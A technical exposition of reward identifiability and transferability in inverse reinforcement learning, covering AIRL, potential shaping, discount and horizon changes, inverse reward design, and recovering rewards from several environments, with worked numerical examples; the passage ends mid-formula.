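Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. They consider true rewards that depend only on the current state, and claim in one theorem that any reward disentangled for all dynamics must also depend only on the current state. The theorem is partly correct, and *f-IRL* (2020), which presents a later method for learning rewards, repeats it.

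The half about actions is correct. Under some dynamics, every action in s leads to the same next state s'. The true reward then makes all these actions equally good. A disentangled reward must do the same, so it must give the same number for each of them. Since s' could be any state, the reward cannot depend on the action.

The reward can still depend on the next state. If r(s) is the true reward, let

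r'(s, s') = r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The optimal action values are Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) under any dynamics. This satisfies the theorem's condition, but r' depends on s' unless Φ is constant. The paper's proof does not cover this case because its only counterexample is the three-state problem with the reward attached to the buttons. Fu and colleagues assume agents that get a bonus for keeping their choices random, but Skalse and colleagues prove that potential shaping lowers those agents' action values by Φ(s) too.

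### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues concluded that an observer who watches an expert in a single environment should look for a reward that depends only on the state. Another of their theorems supports this advice. If the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is "decomposable", then any state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour equals the true reward plus a constant, and so works under any dynamics. An environment is decomposable if a chain of links connects every pair of states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

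The proof starts from the fact that the learned reward r' and the true reward r must be related by

r'(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s')] − f(s)

where f(s) is the amount by which the action values in s differ. Neither r'(s) nor r(s) depends on the action, so E[f(s')] must be the same for every action in s. If the dynamics are deterministic, each action leads to one state, and f must therefore be equal at all the states that the agent can reach from s in one step. The links spread this equality to the whole environment. Then f is constant, and r' differs from r only by a constant.

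When outcomes are uncertain, only the averages of f have to be equal, so the proof fails. A repeated version of the gamble is a counterexample. It has three states, "won", "lost" and "safe", which record what happened last, and the agent faces the same choice in each. One reward gives 4 in "won", 0 in "lost" and 1 in "safe", and the other swaps the 4 and the 0. Both depend only on the state. Every state can lead to all three, so the environment is decomposable. The function f is 4 in "won", −4 in "lost" and 0 in "safe". At even odds, its average is zero whether the agent gambles or not, so the two rewards have the same policy ordering. If the chance of winning rises to 0.9, they recommend different actions.

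*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore limits the recovery result to deterministic dynamics and notes that many environments are stochastic or lack the necessary links.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues built these ideas into an algorithm called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL. It trains a policy and a classifier in alternation. The classifier learns to distinguish the expert's transitions from the policy's, and the policy learns to produce transitions that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. The classifier's estimate of the probability that a transition came from the expert has a particular form:

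D(s, a, s') = exp f(s, a, s') / (exp f(s, a, s') + π(a|s))

Here f is a function that the classifier learns, unrelated to the f in the proof above, and π(a|s) is the current policy's probability of taking action a in state s. The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). If training succeeds, the policy matches the expert and the classifier can do no better than guess, so D is one half everywhere. Then f is the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking a. For the kind of expert that Fu and colleagues assume, this logarithm is the advantage of the action.

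The advantage explains the expert's behaviour perfectly, but it transfers badly. With a state-only true reward,

A(s, a) = r(s) + γE[V(s')] − V(s)

so the advantage is the true reward with the value function V as a shaping potential, averaged over the old dynamics. It rewards the agent for pressing the buttons that used to be good. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

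The h term accounts for the shaping, and g is the reward to carry over to a new environment. In a deterministic, decomposable environment with a state-only true reward, g provably equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value function plus a constant.

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small problems with 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities. The true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When g could also depend on the action, it recovered a shaped advantage. They then drew new transition probabilities and optimised a new policy for each learned reward. The policy trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, while the one trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

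In the second experiment, an agent had to move a point through a maze to a goal. The route went left around a wall during training and right around it in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that also depended on the action encouraged the agent to follow its old route, which the wall now blocked.

In the third experiment, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so that it needed a new gait. With the state-only AIRL reward, the ant learned to turn its body forwards and crawl with its hind legs. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, about two fifths of the 315.5 that the same training algorithm reached with the true reward. With AIRL's state-action reward, the ant failed to move forwards at all, as did a policy copied directly from the expert, which scored −58.8.

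A state-only reward was not enough by itself for good transfer. An older adversarial method, which evaluates whole trajectories instead of single steps, scored −44.8 on the ant with a state-action reward and −43.4 with a state-only one. In the maze it scored −40.2 and −41.8, respectively. But this method also did badly on most tasks where the environment did not change, so these scores are weak evidence about transfer.

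Restricting the reward to states also has a drawback, because a state-only reward cannot express a preference between two actions with the same consequences, such as a preference for less effort. On a benchmark in which a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learns to run, with no change of environment, AIRL scored 1839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one.

### Later tests of AIRL

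Attempts to repeat the transfer results had mixed success. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a variant of AIRL learned to imitate the normal ant, but that the reward it learned failed to retrain the altered one. The variant solved the shifted maze, though its performance varied a lot between runs. The paper suggests that the change to the legs in the original experiment may have made relearning easier, and recommends testing with more varied bodies.

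*oIRL* (2020) tested AIRL on two other altered ants. AIRL's average score over 100 runs was 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg and −11.6 on a "big ant". These scores are not directly comparable with the 130.3 in the original paper because the expert in this study crawled sideways.

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the problem to the algorithm that trains the policy. Several researchers had replaced the original algorithm with soft actor-critic, which learns from fewer samples and gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random. The paper shows that this bonus leaves an extra term in the learned reward that depends on how likely the expert's next actions are, and therefore on the training environment. It recommends learning the reward with an algorithm without the bonus and using soft actor-critic only to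 train the policy in the new environment.

They also replace decomposability with the condition that the matrix P − I has a rank one less than the number of states. Here P contains the probabilities of moving between states when the agent follows the optimal policy, and I is the identity matrix. (The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others.) They motivate the condition with a three-state environment in which one state leads to all three with equal probability and the other two lead only to themselves. This environment is decomposable, but P − I has rank 1 instead of 2.

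In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) call the rank condition necessary and sufficient for recovering the reward up to a constant. They prove that large random matrices satisfy it with high probability, and conclude that AIRL's failures come from the training algorithm rather than the framework.

The repeated gamble shows that the rank condition is not sufficient. With the states in the order "won", "safe", "lost", an agent that always gambles has a matrix P in which every row is (½, 0, ½). The rank of P − I is 2, one less than the number of states, as the condition requires. But the reward for winning and the reward for losing explain the same behaviour. The evidence about the reward comes from comparing the actions the agent took with those it turned down, and P describes only where the agent goes when it follows its policy.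 Better training algorithms may well improve transfer, but the environment can still make two state-only rewards impossible to tell apart.

### How much the worst case matters

The theorems of Skalse and colleagues and of Skalse and Abate are worst-case results. They guarantee that some misleading reward function fits the evidence, but not that a learning algorithm will return it or that the true reward function resembles it.

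Arbitrarily small changes in the odds can reverse the choice only if rewards can be arbitrarily large. If both payoffs of the gamble must lie between 0 and 4, they differ by at most 4. A gamble worth 2 at even odds then stays better than the safe action unless the chance of winning changes by more than 0.25. X reverses the choice at 0.51 only because its payoffs are about a thousand in magnitude, even though they average 2 at even odds. An observer who knows roughly how large the rewards are can rule out X.

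A second objection is that the theorems require rewards that depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues say so, and Skalse and Abate confirm that their two theorems no longer apply if the reward depends only on the state and the action, because reward cannot then be moved between outcomes. Such a reward can still include shaping based on actions, however, and that shaping can fail under new dynamics, as it did in the three-state example.

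The difference is large in a problem with 16 states and 4 actions, the size of the random problems that Fu and colleagues used. The table shows how many independent changes to the reward preserve the differences in return between all policies, and how many of those changes also preserve them under every other dynamics.

| Reward depends on | Numbers in the reward | Undetectable changes | Harmless under all dynamics |
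|---|---|---|---|
| State, action and next state | 1,024 | 976 | 16 |
| State and action | 64 | 16 | 1 |
| State only | 16 | 1 | 1 |

For a reward that depends on the next state, nearly all of the undetectable changes are dangerous. For a state-only reward, the only undetectable change is adding a constant. The last row holds for almost all randomly drawn dynamics. Any other undetectable change would require a function f whose average over next states is the same for all 4 actions in each of the 16 states. That makes 48 equations for 16 numbers, and in general only a constant solves them. This explains why AIRL could recover the true reward in the random problems even though the theorem about decomposable environments does not cover them. The repeated gamble is an exception because its two actions work the same way in every state, which leaves a single equation for three numbers.

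Skalse and Abate note that restricting rewards to functions of the state helps only if the real reward belongs to that class and the learning algorithm chooses from the same class. One can usually rewrite a task so that its reward depends only on states, by adding states that record outcomes, as "won" and "lost" did for the gamble. But Skalse and colleagues point out that an observer may have no data about the added states. Someone who sees the agent gamble but never sees the outcome may wrongly treat the reward as independent of the outcome.

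Skalse and Abate also describe a less pessimistic version of the analysis. Suppose the true reward has a 95% chance of being simple, by some measure, and the learning algorithm always picks a simple reward if one fits. Any guarantee that holds among simple rewards then holds with at least 95% probability. This would help rule out X, whose payoffs are oddly precise, but it would not help the algorithm choose between W and L, which are equally simple. The reason to prefer W is that people who gamble usually want to win, and the choices at even odds contain no evidence of that.

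*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a sufficient condition under which a reward learned from one expert transfers to dynamics close to those of the training environment. For larger changes, researchers have observed the expert under several different dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose those dynamics so that fewer demonstrations are needed.

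## New states, lost options and other time horizons

An environment can change even if the transition probabilities for each action stay the same. It may lose an option or gain new states, and the agent may face a different time limit or discount factor. A difference between two reward functions can be harmless under one of these changes and very harmful under another.

### When the best option disappears

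When A is no longer available in the three-option choice, an agent with R1 = (10, 9, 0) picks B and an agent with R2 = (10, 0, 9) picks C. Each choice earns 9 under the agent's own reward function and 0 under the other agent's.

The can-collecting robot can also lose an option, for example if its charging base breaks. Under the original reward, a robot with a low battery then does best to wait for people to bring it cans, which returns 10, compared with about 9.3 for searching. The second reward constructed for it has the same optimal policies as the original while the base works, but gives −100 for waiting on a low battery and −0.01 for searching on one. Under this reward, the robot with a broken base searches instead, and half the time someone has to rescue it.

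*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes how an engineer can end up with such a reward. Alice is designing a reward for an agent that books flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. At first she penalises only the price, and the agent picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, the agent picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten about overnight flights, because the agent never wrongly picked one. If the only flights left are a $6 overnight one and an $8 daytime one, both with a layover, the agent books the overnight flight, although Alice would have paid the extra $2 to avoid it.

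If two rewards order all policies the same way, losing an option does not give them different optimal policies. The loss removes some policies from the ranking, and both rewards still rank the rest in the same order. They may differ in how they rank policies that use a new option, because the original ranking does not include those policies.

### States that the agent never visited

A reward function learned from behaviour in a simulator without stairs can assign any value to falling down stairs. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for agents that choose noisily and so take every action occasionally. A complete record of such an agent's behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and successor redistribution, except on transitions the agent cannot reach, where the reward can be anything.

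An agent that always acts optimally leaves more open, because it also stays away from places it could reach. Suppose an agent starts in a hall. It can leave by the front door, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, or enter a storeroom. In the storeroom it presses a red or a green button, and then the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9. Here are two possible rewards:

| | First reward | Second reward |
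|---|---|---|
| Leaving by the front door | 5 | 5 |
| Entering the storeroom | 0 | −90 |
| Pressing red | 1 | 100 |
| Pressing green | 2 | 2 |
| Value of entering the storeroom | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | −90 + 0.9 × 100 = 0 |

Under both rewards the agent leaves by the front door, so an observer never sees it in the storeroom. If someone locks the front door, or the agent starts in the storeroom, it presses green under the first reward and red under the second.

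The −90 compensates for the 100 on the red button, which would otherwise lead the agent to enter the storeroom. The reward for entering plus 0.9 times the better button must stay below 5. If the training environment had no door to the storeroom, even this restriction would not apply.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that no guarantee is possible when the reachable states in the new environment are very different from those in the old one. The learned reward for the new states then depends mostly on which rewards the learning algorithm tends to select.

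### A new discount factor

Under new transition probabilities, potential shaping is harmless and successor redistribution is not. Under a new discount factor it is the other way round, because only shaping involves the discount factor. Suppose an engineer shapes a reward for the discount factor γ₁ and the agent uses γ₂. The shaped reward is

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s)

Adding and subtracting γ₂Φ(s') gives

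R'(s, a, s') = [R(s, a, s') + γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s')

The bracketed term is the original reward plus the correct shaping for γ₂, which doesn't change how policies are ranked. The last term is a bonus for arriving in s'. For a given Φ, the bonus is small when γ₁ and γ₂ are close, but Φ can be arbitrarily large, so the bonus can be large even then.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with three states. From s₀ the agent can go straight to s₂, where the episode ends, or take a detour through s₁. The direct route earns a reward of 1, while the detour earns 0 on its first step and 2 on its second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it is better. Shaping the reward with Φ(s₁) = −100 and zero potential elsewhere changes the detour's rewards to −90 on the first step and 102 on the second.

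| Discount factor | Direct route | Detour, original reward | Detour, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.89 | 1 | 1.78 | 0.78 |

The shaping subtracts 90 from the reward at one step and adds 100 at the next. At a discount factor of 0.9, the two amounts cancel exactly. At 0.89, the 100 is discounted to 89, and the net loss of 1 is enough to make the direct route better than the detour. Under the original reward, the detour is optimal at both discount factors.

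Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in nearly every environment. If the discount factor changes, however slightly, some rewards that fit the evidence equally well will have different optimal policies. This holds for any evidence that potential shaping leaves unchanged, such as an agent's optimal policies. The only exceptions are environments where the agent's actions never affect the probabilities of the next state. There the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, so the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal. Skalse and Abate also prove that the rewards that fit the evidence always include pairs whose STARC distance, a measure of their disagreement, is 1 (the maximum) or arbitrarily close to it under the new discount factor.

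An observer who infers a reward from behaviour has to assume some discount factor. Skalse and Abate show that if this assumption is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can have different optimal policies from the true reward, whichever discount factor one uses afterwards.

As with changed odds, these are worst cases that rely on very large numbers. If every potential lies between −10 and 10, changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 produces bonuses totalling at most 0.01 × 10/(1 − 0.89), or about 0.9. But the limit is much higher for agents that look far ahead. With the same potentials, a change from 0.99 to 0.999 allows a total of up to 0.009 × 10/(1 − 0.999) = 90.

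*Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) creates the mismatch on purpose. It builds the potential with the task's own discount factor γ but starts training with a discount factor of zero. The agent then maximises only its next reward, which includes the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s), so it strongly favours states with a high potential. As the discount factor rises to γ during training, the unwanted bonus shrinks to zero and the optimal policy is again that of the original task.

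### When the episode stops early

Potential shaping also assumes something about how episodes end. If a time limit stops the agent after T steps, the telescoping sum leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from the return of every policy that starts in s₀, but it also adds γᵀΦ(s_T), which rewards the agent for being in a high-potential state when time runs out. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the last state depends on the policy, so the policy that maximises the shaped return may not maximise the original one.

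The effect is clearest in the robot example when the episode lasts a single step. As before, Φ(high) = 10, Φ(low) = 0 and γ = 0.9. The table gives the average reward for that step.

| Battery and action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Shaped, with the last potential set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, search | 2 | −3.5 | −8 |
| High, wait | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Low, recharge | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Low, wait | 1 | 1 | 1 |
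| Low, search | −0.5 | 4 | −0.5 |

With one step left, the robot should search on a high battery and wait on a low one, since a full battery is no use to it afterwards. Under the shaped reward, it should instead wait on a high battery and recharge on a low one, because it gets a bonus for ending with a high battery. This bonus shrinks as episodes get longer. After 50 steps it is only about 0.05, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it is still about 6.

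Time limits are hard to avoid, because a learning algorithm can't wait for an endless episode to finish. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) says it is extremely common to split training into finite episodes, which also gives the agent more varied experience. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Eck and colleagues first noted the problem in 2016, and Grześ published a solution in 2017, which is to treat the potential as zero at the last step, whatever state the agent is in. The leftover is then zero, so the last column of the table has the same best actions as the original reward.

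Terminal states need a potential of zero for the same reason. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that no step follows a terminal state, so the shaping can't subtract that state's potential again and the agent would keep whatever it received on arrival. Some methods learn the potential during training instead of having an engineer specify it. Bahrpeyma warns that the learning process does not ensure that such a potential is zero at terminal states, so the engineer has to set it to zero there explicitly.

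Always setting the last potential to zero has a drawback when the only reward is for reaching a distant goal, because every episode that fails to reach it has the same return, however close the agent came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end of an episode to speed up learning, even though this may change the optimal policy.

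### Why a constant bonus can change the optimum

An agent could finish for a reward of 5 or continue for 0. Once it got an extra 1 on every step, it stopped finishing. With γ = 0.9, the extra 1 is equivalent to shaping with a potential of −10 in every state, including the one where the episode ends. This leaves a term of −10γᵀ in the return of an agent that finishes after T steps, which penalises ending the episode.

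Finishing at once gives a return of 5 + 10 − 9 = 6, where the 10 comes from the potential of the starting state and the 9 is the fine. An agent that never finishes gets the 10 and avoids the fine. The fine also shrinks with delay, to about 1.2 after 20 steps.

A negative constant has the opposite effect and encourages the agent to end the episode. Engineers often subtract a little from the reward on every step to make an agent hurry. Suppose a goal with a reward of 10 is ten steps away, and a pit with a reward of 0, which also ends the episode, is one step away. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the goal returns about 3.9, so the optimal policy is to go there. Subtracting 1 from the reward on every step changes the return to about −2.6 for the goal and −1 for the pit, so the optimal policy becomes jumping into the pit.

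A constant does no harm if every episode has the same fixed length, because every policy then collects it equally often.

### Inverse reward design

When an engineer tests a reward in one environment, many other rewards would pass the same tests. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should take this into account. The engineer writes a proxy reward for the robot to optimise and checks that it leads to good behaviour in a training environment. The robot treats the proxy as evidence about the true reward, rather than as the definition of its task, and relies on it only as far as the training environment could test it.

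In the paper's running example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't anticipate that the robot might meet lava, so her proxy reward contains no penalty for it. A reward with a huge lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour in a training environment without lava, so the robot should consider both rewards possible.

The method has three steps. The first is a model of the engineer. She is more likely to choose a proxy the better its results are by her true reward:

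P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training)

The number β measures how good the designer is at designing rewards. When β is zero, she picks a proxy reward at random, and as β grows, she makes fewer mistakes.

In the second step, the robot uses Bayes' rule to turn this into a probability for each possible true reward. Each reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares on a route. No route in training crosses lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect the formula, and seeing the proxy doesn't change the robot's beliefs about that weight.

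The exact calculation would require comparing the proxy with every other proxy the engineer could have chosen and solving a planning problem for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One compares the proxy with a random sample of alternatives. The other computes how the robot would behave in training under the proxy, then applies inverse reinforcement learning to that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it.

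In the third step, the robot draws a set of possible rewards from its beliefs and picks a route that does well under the worst of them. Suppose a shortcut crosses one square of lava, and the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10 or 10. The lava's expected reward is zero, so a robot that maximised expected reward would take the shortcut. This more cautious robot goes round, because in the worst case the lava would reduce its reward by 10.

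The zero point matters again for this kind of caution. Adding a constant to one of the possible rewards doesn't change which route is best under it, but it can change which reward counts as the worst. The possible rewards therefore need a common point of comparison. Of the options Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, setting the reward of the robot's average behaviour in training to zero worked best.

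"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on a grid called Lavaland and measured how often the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In the easiest version, the robot could recognise each terrain, including lava, and it reliably avoided the lava. In a second version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on lava one detected grass and the other a target. The robot again did better than one that followed the proxy reward literally, because it headed for squares that both sensors recognised as a target.

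In the hardest version, the robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The proxy gave 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the engineer fitted this reward directly to the 50 numbers, inverse reward design worked about as well as in the easy versions. It did worse when she first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it as a target.

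The experiment used simulated engineers and a simple world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the cautious planner avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, so the robot would also walk around a giant pot of gold. They expected the robot to need to ask the engineer further questions.

Mindermann and colleagues developed such questions. In the flight example, the finished proxy shows only that Alice likes the $7 flight best. With their method, she also chooses between two rewards that would book other flights, the $6 overnight one and the $8 daytime one. Her answer reveals how much she dislikes flying overnight. In tests with simulated designers, rewards inferred from as few as five questions with small sets of options did better in new environments than rewards inferred by standard inverse reward design.

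Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each training environment and combined these as evidence about one true reward. In their main studies, on grid navigation and a robot arm, this took people 51.4% less time on average than writing a single reward for all the environments. The shortfall from the best possible behaviour in new environments was also 69.8% smaller with the combined result. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. Otherwise the two approaches did about equally well.

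The engineer still has to think of the right environments to test. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) instead uses an algorithm to look for an environment where the engineer's answer would best narrow down the remaining rewards. Fourteen robotics experts tried it on a simulated car that had to change lanes. With the resulting rewards, the car broke fewer driving rules in new environments than it did with rewards designed on random or especially crowded roads. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, and in several the car broke no rule but only just avoided a collision.

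## How behaviour in several environments separates equivalent rewards

An agent's behaviour in one environment is consistent with a set of rewards, and its behaviour in a second environment is consistent with another set. If the agent has the same reward in both environments, that reward must lie in the intersection of the two sets. Each further environment either shrinks the intersection or leaves it unchanged.

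### Two roads to work

A driver can take a toll road, which always gets her to work on time, or a free road, on which she arrives either early or late. Let the rewards for arriving on time, early and late be 0, e and l respectively. On ordinary days the free road gets her there early with probability 0.6, so its value is 0.6e + 0.4l. If she chooses optimally and takes the free road, this value can't be negative.

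Very different drivers fit that description. The free road is worth 1 with e = 5 and l = −5, but also with e = −5 and l = 10, which describes someone who dislikes being early and loves being late. Suppose roadworks cut the chance of arriving early to 0.2. The free road is then worth −3 to the first driver and 7 to the second. If the observed driver switches to the toll road, she can't have the second driver's rewards.

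Her two choices require 0.6e + 0.4l ≥ 0 and 0.2e + 0.8l ≤ 0. Both hold only if e is at least zero and l lies between −1.5e and −0.25e. So she likes being early at least as much as being on time, and likes being late no more than being on time. The choices don't show how strong these preferences are, because the (e, l) pairs (5, −5), (500, −500) and (0, 0) all satisfy both inequalities.

A noisy driver reveals more. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational with an inverse temperature of 1, so that she picks each road with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. With e = 5 and l = −5 she takes the free road on 73% of ordinary days and on 4.7% of days with roadworks. The logarithm of the odds gives back the difference in value between the roads, 1 in one case and −3 in the other. An observer can then solve

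0.6e + 0.4l = 1

0.2e + 0.8l = −3

and the only solution is e = 5, l = −5.

This calculation assumes that she cares only about when she arrives. She might also enjoy or dislike the free road itself, by an amount c. The free road is then worth c + pe + (1 − p)l, where p is the chance of arriving early. The rewards c = 0, e = 5, l = −5 and c = −3, e = 8, l = −2 both give −5 + 10p, so no change in the free road's odds can separate them. Changing the toll road's odds does separate them. If the toll road now gets her there early half the time and the free road is back to its usual odds, she takes the free road on 18% of days under the first reward and 5% under the second. Adding environments therefore helps only if they differ in a way that affects the candidate rewards differently.

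### An observer who chooses the environments

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity in a reward into a part that experiments can remove and a part that they can't. They consider optimal agents whose reward depends only on the state. No experiment can reveal the unit or the zero point of such a reward, or rule out a constant reward. They set the constant reward aside and ask how quickly an observer can eliminate the removable part of the ambiguity.

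An observer who can choose any transition probabilities can separate equivalent rewards very quickly. To compare two states, she gives the agent one action that keeps it in the first state and another that moves it to the second. The agent's choice shows which state has the higher reward. One environment can contain many such pairs, so she can run a knockout tournament in which each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar tournament finds the worst.

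In every remaining state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. She adjusts α in each new environment, halving the range that could contain the agent's point of indifference. With 16 states, four environments identify the best state and four more the worst. Seven halvings then place each of the other rewards in an interval less than a hundredth of the full range. The total is 15 environments, and it grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision.

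Few observers have such power. Amin and Singh also consider one who can only put up walls in a maze. An agent that always takes the shortest route to location x may also value location y, but less. If the observer builds walls that leave y 4 steps away and x 11, and the agent goes to y, the observer learns that the agent values y and something about the ratio of the two rewards. When the choice of environments is limited, Amin and Singh propose always picking the one guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate rewards. They prove that this greedy rule can do almost as well as the best possible strategy with only a logarithmic factor more environments.

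They tested the approach on 10-by-10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best of the many single-maze methods they tried misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5.

### When two environments are enough

Noisy agents can reveal a reward that depends on the action as well as the state, and two environments may suffice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume an agent that gets a bonus for keeping its choices random, with a known weight λ on the bonus. They first show what one environment leaves open. For an observed policy π and any function v of the state, exactly one reward explains the policy and has v as its value function:

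r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

The policy determines the first term but leaves v free, so n numbers remain unknown in an environment with n states. This happens because the agent's choices depend on its immediate reward and the value of its next state combined.

A second environment gives another equation of the same form, with its own policy, dynamics and value function. Both equations have the same reward on the left, so their right-hand sides must be equal for every state and action. With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations for 2n unknowns. A change to the reward leaves the agent's policy the same in both environments only if it can be written as v(s) − γE[v(s')] under each set of dynamics, possibly with a different v for each. Adding a constant is always such a change. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if no other change qualifies, and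 prove that the two policies then determine the reward up to a constant. Amin and Singh's result left the scale of the reward ambiguous, but here it is determined, because doubling the reward with λ fixed would make the agent's choices less random.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. The test uses the matrix I − γTₐ for each action a, where I is the identity matrix, γ is the discount factor and Tₐ is the matrix of transition probabilities between states. These matrices are stacked for all the actions, and the stacks for the two environments are placed side by side, which gives a matrix with 2n columns for n states. Its rank can't exceed 2n − 1, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour in either environment. Rolland and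 colleagues prove that the reward is recoverable up to a constant if and only if the rank equals 2n − 1. This condition held in all 100 of their randomly drawn pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held on a grid of 100 squares where the agent's moves went astray with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other.

The two environments can have the same dynamics if the agents have different discount factors. Rolland and colleagues show that such a pair separates equivalent rewards exactly when only constant functions of the state have the same expected value after every action. A single environment determines a state-only reward under exactly this condition, so the repeated gamble fails here too.

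A deadline can have a similar effect within one environment. With one step left, an agent considers only its next reward and any final payoff. With two steps left, it also considers where the first step will take it. Its policies at different distances from the deadline therefore give different evidence about the same reward. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer who knows the final payoff can recover a reward that doesn't change over time, up to a constant. The result requires that the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps, and that its possible plans differ enough in how long they keep it in each state.

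### What no number of environments reveals

Rolland and colleagues prove that if a problem contains a variable the agent can't influence, such as the weather or the state of the economy, no number of environments determines the reward up to a constant. For example, a farmer can't make sunny days more common, so adding a bonus for sunny days to the farmer's reward raises the return of every policy by the same amount in each environment.

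This ambiguity does no harm as long as the weather stays outside the farmer's control. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask the less demanding question of whether every reward that fits the behaviour in two environments also leads to optimal behaviour in a third. They prove that it does if and only if watching the agent in the third environment would add no information about the reward. This condition, too, can be checked by comparing the ranks of two matrices.

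One test used a grid on which wind pushed the agent, with 400 combinations of position and wind direction. After four agents had acted under different distributions of wind, further agents added no information. The recovered reward was still not the true one, but it produced the optimal policy under a new distribution of wind.

Another test used a model of a firm that invests while its productivity fluctuates at random. The matrix had a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. Even so, data from two environments with mild fluctuations were enough to predict the firm's behaviour when the fluctuations were more than ten times as large. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, they could recover the three weights exactly.

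### Environments that differ too little

The rank condition is either met or not, and it assumes the observer knows each policy exactly. When the observer has only a finite record of choices, two environments can meet the condition and still be almost no help in separating equivalent rewards.

Suppose the roadworks change the driver's chance of arriving early only from 0.6 to 0.61. The free road is now worth 1.1 to her, and she takes it 75% of the time. An observer who sees her take it 72% of the time would estimate its value at about 0.95. An error of this size is common in a record of 100 trips. The two equations then give e = −1 and l = 4, so the observer concludes that she likes being late. If the chance changed to 0.2 instead, the same error of 0.15 in the value would give e = 5.15 and l = −5.23, which is close to the truth.

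On a graph of e against l, each environment restricts the reward to a line. The lines for 0.6 and 0.2 cross at 42 degrees, so a slight shift in one line moves the crossing point only slightly. The lines for 0.6 and 0.61 cross at about 1 degree, so the same shift moves the crossing point a long way.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour generalise this picture in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They measure the difference between two environments by the principal angles between their sets of undetectable changes, which are the counterpart of the angle between two lines in higher dimensions. The smallest angle is always zero because both sets contain the constant shifts. The next one, θ₂, is positive exactly when the rank condition holds. Suppose that each of two observed agents falls short of optimal by at most ε̂ under the learned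 reward. Then an agent trained on that reward, under any dynamics, loses at most

ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)]

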